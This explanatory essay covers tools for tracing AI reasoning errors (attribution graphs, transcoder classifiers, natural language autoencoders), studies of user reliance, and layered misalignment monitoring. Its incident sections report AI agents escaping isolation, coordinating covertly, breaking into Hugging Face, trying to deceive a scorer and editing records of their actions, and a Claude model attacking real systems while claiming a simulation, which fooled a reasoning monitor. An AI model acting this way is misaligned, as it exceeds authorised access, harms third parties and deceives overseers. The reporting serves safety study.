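When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The title is an understandable choice, because Karpathy and the paper are both well known in the same field. The researchers wanted to find out why Claude hadn't said that it didn't know.

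The researchers started with simpler questions. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered.

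The made-up numbers below show how these influences could combine. With the attention patterns fixed, each input is its source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. In this simplified version, the "can't answer" feature is active if its inputs add up to more than zero.

| Input to "can't answer" | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user is asking the assistant | +4 | +4 | +4 |
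| Unfamiliar name | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −9 | −5 |
| Error node | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

In the real graph for Karpathy, the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The hypothesis was that recognising the name was enough to switch off Claude's refusal, even though Claude lacked the answer. In the table, halving the −5 would raise the total to 2, and Claude would decline to answer.

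Experiments on the original model were mostly consistent with this account. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer the question about Karpathy. When they boosted the same features, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin and invented an answer about a less famous researcher whose papers it had previously said it could not name.

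This explains the error better than Claude's written answer could, since the text never mentions a default refusal. But it covers a single factual question with a short answer. A wrong chain of thought may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own graph, so an investigator would first have to choose which token to trace, and resampling the text can help with that.

### What the graph leaves out

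Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they don't show how often the method would explain a typical error.

Error nodes show part of what the graph leaves out. In the Karpathy column above, the error node supplies 0.5 of the 9.5 units of positive and negative input, so about 5% of the influence on that feature has no interpretation. The real share varies between prompts. The graph also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model drew on one token instead of another. When the researchers traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction seemed to work by changing these patterns, and the graph didn't capture it. Anthropic has since extended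 its graphs to cover some of this computation.

A more basic objection is that the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model by a different route. Lindsey and colleagues call this "mechanistic unfaithfulness" and agree that it can happen. They rely on step 5, the experiments on the original model, to catch it, but some of those experiments are weaker checks than they appear. They intervene by holding features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that any direct effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the original model's answer.

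An unnaturally strong intervention can also change an answer for the wrong reason. In the experiments on refusals, getting an interesting effect required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Contrary to one prediction, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy experiment is therefore good evidence that the "known answer" features contributed to the error, but weaker evidence that they were the main cause.

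Another response is to trace errors through the model's own neurons instead of a replacement. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think of these neurons as hopelessly tangled. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model seemed interpretable, but he says ordinary improvements to the model's design make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, investigators could trace errors this way and avoid the differences that a transcoder introduces.

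### Checking a step from its graph

Reading graphs by hand is slow, so researchers at Meta trained a classifier to do it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the graph of a correct reasoning step differs from that of a faulty one. They fitted transcoders to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and built a graph for each step. They kept the nodes and edges that accounted for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%. They then summarised the graph as a list of numbers:

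- how many features were active, and how certain the model was of its next token;
- how strongly the features were active, how much influence they had, and in which layers they occurred;
- how densely the nodes were connected, and whether a few of them acted as hubs.

The classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. For Boolean logic and arithmetic, a program supplied the correct labels. For the school math problems in GSM8K, a larger language model judged each step, and the team checked a substantial share of its labels by hand.

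| AUROC for finding faulty steps | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Better of two hidden-state probes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The best baselines used only the model's next-token scores. The probes, which took the average hidden state of a step as input, did little better than guessing. Correctness probes have done much better in other studies, but most of those probes predicted whether a whole answer was wrong, which is a different task.

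Despite its high AUROC, the classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so among 10,000 of them, an operator would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps. In plots of the graph measurements, the faulty steps lay inside the range of the correct ones, while some correct steps lay in an area with no faulty ones. The method may therefore be better at confirming that some steps are correct than at proving that others are wrong.

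The pattern that indicates an error also differs between tasks. The next table shows how the classifier performed when the team trained it on one task and tested it on another.

| Training task | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

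Classifiers trained on one task and tested on another beat the best baseline in only one of six cases, when trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean logic. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, so one classifier can learn several patterns if it has examples of each. A developer who doesn't know which tasks users will bring may not have those examples.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graph to correct two errors. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7, and answered 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the team used the graph to find an unusually active feature in the last layer associated with multiplying. They re-ran the model up to that point and held the feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer.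 They corrected the other error by boosting a feature that was too weak.

Because the multiplication feature was in the last layer, switching it off was almost the same as blocking the model from writing the multiplication. The experiment confirms that the feature carried the mistake into the text, but doesn't explain why the feature was active too early. A mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude suggests a possible cause. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" both pushed Claude to output 9 and passed the 9 on to the multiplication. Other features, which represented the type of expression, helped determine which effect was stronger. A fault in similar features could cause Llama's mistake, but nobody has tested this. The two successful corrections also don't show how often such interventions would spoil correct steps.

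The classifier judges one step at a time and does not need the final answer, so it could in principle run as a live monitor. This would require training transcoders for every layer of the model, running the model with them in place, and building and analysing a new graph at each step. Zhao and colleagues consider this too computationally intensive for a practical verifier and present the method as a scientific instrument. The connections between nodes take the most work to obtain but seem to matter least. On arithmetic, leaving out the measurements of these connections lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the measurements of activity and influence lowered it to 0.88.

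### Telling a hard problem from a lost trace

Transcoder features can be useful without a graph. After a wrong answer, an operator may want to know whether the model could have solved the problem at all. In their October 2026 experiments, Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier that uses the transcoder activations from layers 19 to 24 of one finished wrong trace per problem. It predicts whether the model lacks the capability to solve the problem or the trace went wrong at a single step.

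The classifier's AUROC was higher than the best baseline without hidden states by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. These gains are very similar, though only the 8B gain met the team's minimum of 0.05. In each of six repetitions at both sizes, the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero but included 0.05. The activations help, but it is uncertain whether the true gain is above 0.05 for either model.

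The same classifier did worse when given the hidden states instead of the transcoder activations. A transcoder computes its activations from the hidden states, so it can't add information, but it can make the information easier for a classifier to use. The transcoder activations also contain 40 to 64 times as many numbers, which the team suspects explains part of the difference. The team did not test this with a random encoding of the same size, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the features being interpretable.

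Once trained, the classifier needs only one wrong trace and no rollouts. But someone must already know the answer is wrong, and the test excluded near misses.

### Translating hidden states into sentences

A newer group of tools describes hidden states in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the hidden state for a single token and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the hidden state from that description alone. In training, the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reproduction is more accurate.

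The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean hidden state)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The team also checked descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its hidden state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made the related words match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's hidden state. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about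 half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Still, the experiment shows that a description can contain something that affects the model's later output.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it had concluded from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. These mismatched pairs were evidence of the cause that did not depend on the tool that produced the descriptions.

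Tests on wrong answers have been less encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol marking the right option, followed by one with the symbol on a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading symbol and checked whether its answer changed. A language model then had to judge from the description alone whether the symbol had influenced the answer. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not afterwards. Design changes that helped with most other tests, such as reading 28 layers instead of one, did not help here.

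Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading hidden states, including this one, predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone. An investigator who suspects a hint can remove it and run the model again, which is how Bazzani and Mossing obtained their correct labels. A description would be most useful when nobody has suspected the right cause.

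The researchers also tested whether descriptions reveal that a model knows it is making something up. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the tool that generates the descriptions.

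### What a good reconstruction proves

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can allow an accurate reconstruction and still be false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a poem about the sea" whenever the model lost a minus sign, and never otherwise. The reconstructor could learn this pattern and recover the hidden state perfectly, even though the description was nonsense. Reconstruction tests whether the text identifies a hidden state. Šekrst and Geld compare relying on this test to treating a chain of thought as a report of the model's computation.

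Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. They keep the text readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by another model, and by penalising it for drifting too far from its original style. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that started from implausible descriptions instead, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe. Training for reconstruction raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When the researchers started from plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict these results, though the researchers caution that it is unknown whether they apply at larger scale.

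Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar when Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems without writing any working. The share of descriptions that mentioned a plausible technique for solving the problem rose early in training and then declined, although the reconstructions kept improving. An investigator who chose the version with the best reconstruction score would therefore get less help with this kind of reasoning.

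False details are common too. If a text is about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), further training does not reduce the rate of verifiably false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Neither rule would help much with an arithmetic slip, where the specific number or sign matters.

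As one remedy, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but too much of this training made them vague. The judge could check only claims about the text the model was reading, so the remedy doesn't ensure that claims about the model's reasoning are true.

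Chen's method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction task instead. It rewards a description according to the whole distribution of hidden states that fit it. Suppose a hidden state is a single number. Of the states that fit one description, half are −1 and half are +1. Of those that fit another, three quarters are 0, an eighth are −2 and an eighth are +2. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions get the same reward under the usual method. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported details and kept the gains in usefulness.

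The verbalizer may also reveal nothing that a reader couldn't get from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for the possibility that the tool simply rewrites the nearby words. The study tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they were not just copying, although a good guesser might have worked it out from the hints. Bazzani and Mossing compared the descriptions with the text more directly. Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text, but a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better with the text alone. The descriptions can therefore contain information that is in the original model but missing from its answers,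 though a more capable reader may not need them.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) accept text recovery as the goal in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their tool reconstructs the source text from a hidden state, and a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. Anyone can inspect the reconstruction, which makes invented details easier to spot. But someone investigating a reasoning error already has the source text and needs to know what the model did with it.

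Tools that output single words leave less room for made-up explanations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one fixed calculation per layer to list the concepts that a hidden state represents. They report, as a preliminary finding, that in their tests it found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Such a list could help trace the sign error if it included "−18" at one layer and "18" at the next, though an intervention would still be needed to test whether the change affected the answer.

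### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, built from interpretable parts and the connections between them, but that has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

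Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on tracing errors. The first is that models are becoming harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The second is that Anthropic needs to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including in its investigations of recent incidents, and these causes often depend on what the model was computing when it acted.

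Lindsey's team has had more success in translating internal activity into text than in explaining whole mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such translation tools, which were first used to investigate behaviour afterwards. The verbalizer has to write a whole description for each hidden state it reads, which limits how widely it can be used. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the hidden states of neighbouring tokens. This helped reveal fabrications that extended over many tokens, but it hid signals concentrated in one place, as a sign error might be. The team does not yet consider the translation tools reliable enough to serve as a primary defence.

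## What users and developers learn in practice

If a model answers 21 to the sign-error problem, its developer may be able to read the whole trace, inspect the hidden states and rerun the model from the end of step 2. The user usually sees only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, and rarely gets a calibrated warning that the answer may be wrong.

### What a published error rate tells a user

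Users can look up how often a model makes mistakes. In autumn 2026, for example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published figures on how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. The table shows made-up results for two models on 100 questions.

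| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong guesses | 15 | 12 |
| Declined to answer | 15 | 48 |
| Guessing rate | 15/30 = 50% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 15/85 = 18% | 12/52 = 23% |

Model B guesses less often, but its answers are more likely to be wrong because it has learned fewer of the facts. The last row is closer to what a user needs, though it applies only to questions like those in the test.

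Neither rate shows which answers are wrong. Labeling every answer from Model A "18% chance of error" would be accurate on average in this test, but a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs evidence about that answer.

### How warnings and explanations change reliance

A warning is most useful if it makes people rely less on wrong answers without putting them off right ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of discouraging misplaced trust in a study of 400 people. The tasks were logic questions from a law school admission test and estimates of quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The interventions, which included a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people rely on the model more appropriately overall.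 In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

A warning can reduce misplaced trust and still be unhelpful. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, all with the same warning. The warning lowers the share of right answers that users accept from 90% to 75%, and the share of wrong answers from 60% to 40%. Users now reject 20 more wrong answers, but also 135 more right ones. If the warning appeared only on answers a detector flags as suspicious, users would reject fewer right answers, provided the detector is precise enough to meet the break-even rule.

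*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations that gave supporting details made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give readers something to check, which a fluent and consistent explanation may not.

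Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for live monitoring because the internal confidence gave information about each particular answer, though it would not help with mistakes the model was confident about.

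Users who see the reasoning as well as the answer can learn more about what influenced the model, but how much more depends on the model and the influence. In Young's study of misleading hints, GPT-OSS-120B gave 819 wrong answers after following a hint. None of those answers contained hint-related words, but 93.0% of the reasoning behind them did. Across all twelve models, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 38.7% of cases when the hint was a professor's opinion, and in 62.7% when it was information the model should not have had, such as a leaked answer key. A user who saw only the answer would therefore be more likely to learn about the professor's opinion than about the leak. Young searched the full reasoning, so these figures do not measure how often the words would appear in the summaries that some services provide.

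### OpenAI's layered monitoring

A developer can combine internal signals with the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that the company uses to monitor its own internal traffic. The system looks for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents rather than arithmetic mistakes, but it uses some of the same tools. It has four automated layers, followed by people:

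1. activation probes;
2. a reviewer, which is itself a model;
3. an investigative agent;
4. an automated investigation;
5. a human response.

Layers let an operator run a light check on every session and more intensive checks on only a few. Suppose a company has a million agent sessions, 100 of them harmful, and each layer examines only what the previous one flagged. The probes flag 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Of the sessions it receives, the reviewer flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, and the investigative agent then flags 95% and 10%, respectively. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how each layer reduces the number of sessions under review.

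| Still flagged after | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 90 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer | 81 | 200 |
| Investigative agent | 77 | 20 |

Staff would have 97 cases to examine instead of 10,089, and about four in five would be harmful. But 23 harmful sessions would have gone undetected, including 10 that the probes missed and no later layer could recover. An operator can estimate such misses only by also checking traffic that raised no alarm. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic, tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and has testers try to defeat it (red-teaming).

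The same design would be harder to justify for ordinary reasoning errors. Wrong sums are more common than agents breaking into computer systems and usually do less damage, so fully investigating every alarm would rarely be worth the effort.

### The alarm that did not sound in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they gained internet access, communicated with one another on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July.

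OpenAI already had monitors that read the chain of thought, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says in its technical report that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

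A text monitor could plausibly have worked here, because some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. However, the claim concerns the August version of the monitoring system, applied to an incident that OpenAI already understood. For its retrospective analysis, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make a monitor better at catching the behaviours involved. If the August system included those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. A fairer test would use an incident that played no part in improving the monitor and count false alarms on harmless runs.

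An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. They repaired the affected service, which also erased the message board, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

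For the most severe alerts, the company now requires the people on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule will interrupt some harmless experiments, but that is much less serious than another break-in. Applying the same rule to every suspected arithmetic error could make a service unusable.

OpenAI also used its monitors retrospectively and found that attempts to probe the training environment for ways to cheat, and severe forms of unauthorised communication, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. A monitor that wasn't running during an incident can still help explain it afterwards, as long as the traces survive.

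### What METR could reconstruct

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the same incident by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with full chains of thought, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

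The investigators had the traces and the outcome, so they could identify a mistake that a live monitor might have missed. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving them. They believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. They had assumed that a published description of the test applied to their version, but METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts for this. A monitor could have flagged the agents' conduct from the text alone, but it would have needed information about how the scorer worked to recognise that their belief was false.

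The two reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. OpenAI also describes the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer, so the accounts overlap. Researchers could separate the motives by rerunning the agents with an accurate description of the scorer and checking whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

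The investigators couldn't run that experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Cutting off access to a model that has attacked real systems is sensible, but it removes the best way to test explanations of its behaviour. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

A strong correlation is good evidence that the impossible tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The correlation does not show whether the same agents would have behaved well if they had received solvable tasks or a clear way to give up.

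In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The result does not show which part of that setup caused the drop.

The choice of transcripts also affected what METR learned. It first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it received a broader set covering nearly all the agents that had used the message board. The team discovered only then that a word it had taken for a stage in a joint project was an agent's name. To check how complete the new set was, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that produced each one. It estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board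 activity.

The team had too much text to read alone, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The team checked what it could but expects it missed other errors. Some agents had also altered records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the team found was small and obvious.

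None of METR's evidence came from the model's hidden states. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's technical report mentions activations or interpretability. He concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals. Reading them could have provided evidence independent of what the agents wrote, but Henry acknowledges that interpretability tools are still poorly suited to long episodes involving many agents.

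### How Anthropic revised its own explanation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, the company had suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company based that explanation largely on Claude's chain of thought, and now says it should not have made such a strong claim on that evidence.

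The later assessment used several kinds of evidence. The table gives the main results for Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct worried the company most.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Re-runs with edited evidence | Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed its actions; only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
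| Individual tool outputs shown to separate copies | The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system |
| Follow-up questions | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Activations | Weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it |

The re-runs are the most informative. If the model had attacked mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Instead, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and continued. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence to favour continuing. Unambiguous evidence did stop the model, so its beliefs about its surroundings still made some difference.

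Re-runs also showed that, in another incident, an internal research model was less reliable than its original trace suggested. The model had identified its target as real and stopped, but when the investigators resampled from points in that trace, it continued the attack in most of the new continuations. Claude Opus 4.7 had also identified its target as a real company, and adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. A missing authorisation check is a more specific diagnosis than "misbehaved", and gives developers something they could train or test for.

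Anthropic then tested which monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they treated the model's written claim that the environment was simulated as true. OpenAI's incident seems to have been easier for text monitors to catch because the agents often described their actions as unauthorised. When a model's mistaken or biased reasoning makes its conduct look harmless, a monitor that relies on the same text can reach the same wrong conclusion.

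A developer can also search for similar cases, though the search may miss some. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The company could not identify a single root cause in training. It simulated the Mythos 5 incident to estimate the chance of recurrence. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may be a poor guide to their behaviour on real systems.

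### Human oversight and explanation in EU law

The EU AI Act requires some form of both catching errors as they happen and explaining them afterwards, but only in certain settings. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Depending on the system, an overseer must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some decisions about public benefits.

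Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation after an organisation makes certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and it applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover everyday chatbot errors such as a wrong sum. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

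The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements that include Article 14 until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, so the right to an explanation would start before the duty to design systems for human oversight.

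Article 86 does not require anyone to trace a model's hidden states. But an organisation that passed on only the model's written reasoning could leave out something that affected the decision. The models that Bürger and colleagues studied, for example, used a patient's sex without mentioning it. An organisation that bought the system from another company may also lack the traces or model access needed to check for such omissions.

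### Which questions each audience can answer

The table assumes a user with no special access and a developer with full traces, hidden states and the ability to rerun the model.

| Question | User, live | User, afterwards | Developer, live | Developer, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer wrong? | Rarely known; at best, the service shows a calibrated warning | Yes, if the user can check it against a source or calculation | An estimated risk, with misses and false alarms | Yes, given a trustworthy reference answer |
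| Which step? | Only if the service shows the working and the user can check it | The same, though knowing the right answer helps | A text monitor can name a false step; a probe's score usually can't | Often, from labels and rollouts, but the step depends on the definition of an error |
| Would a retry help? | Unknown | The user can try, but needs a way to tell which answer is right | An average estimate, from repair and damage rates measured earlier | Yes, as an estimated success rate from repeated runs |
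| What caused it? | Unknown | The model can suggest a cause, which the user can test by changing the question | An alarm may suggest a type of error but doesn't establish its cause | Sometimes, if changing the suspected cause changes the result |
| Will it recur? | Unknown | Repeating similar questions gives a rough idea | Unknown for one trace; alarm counts can show a trend | An estimated rate on similar tests, which may not hold in real use |
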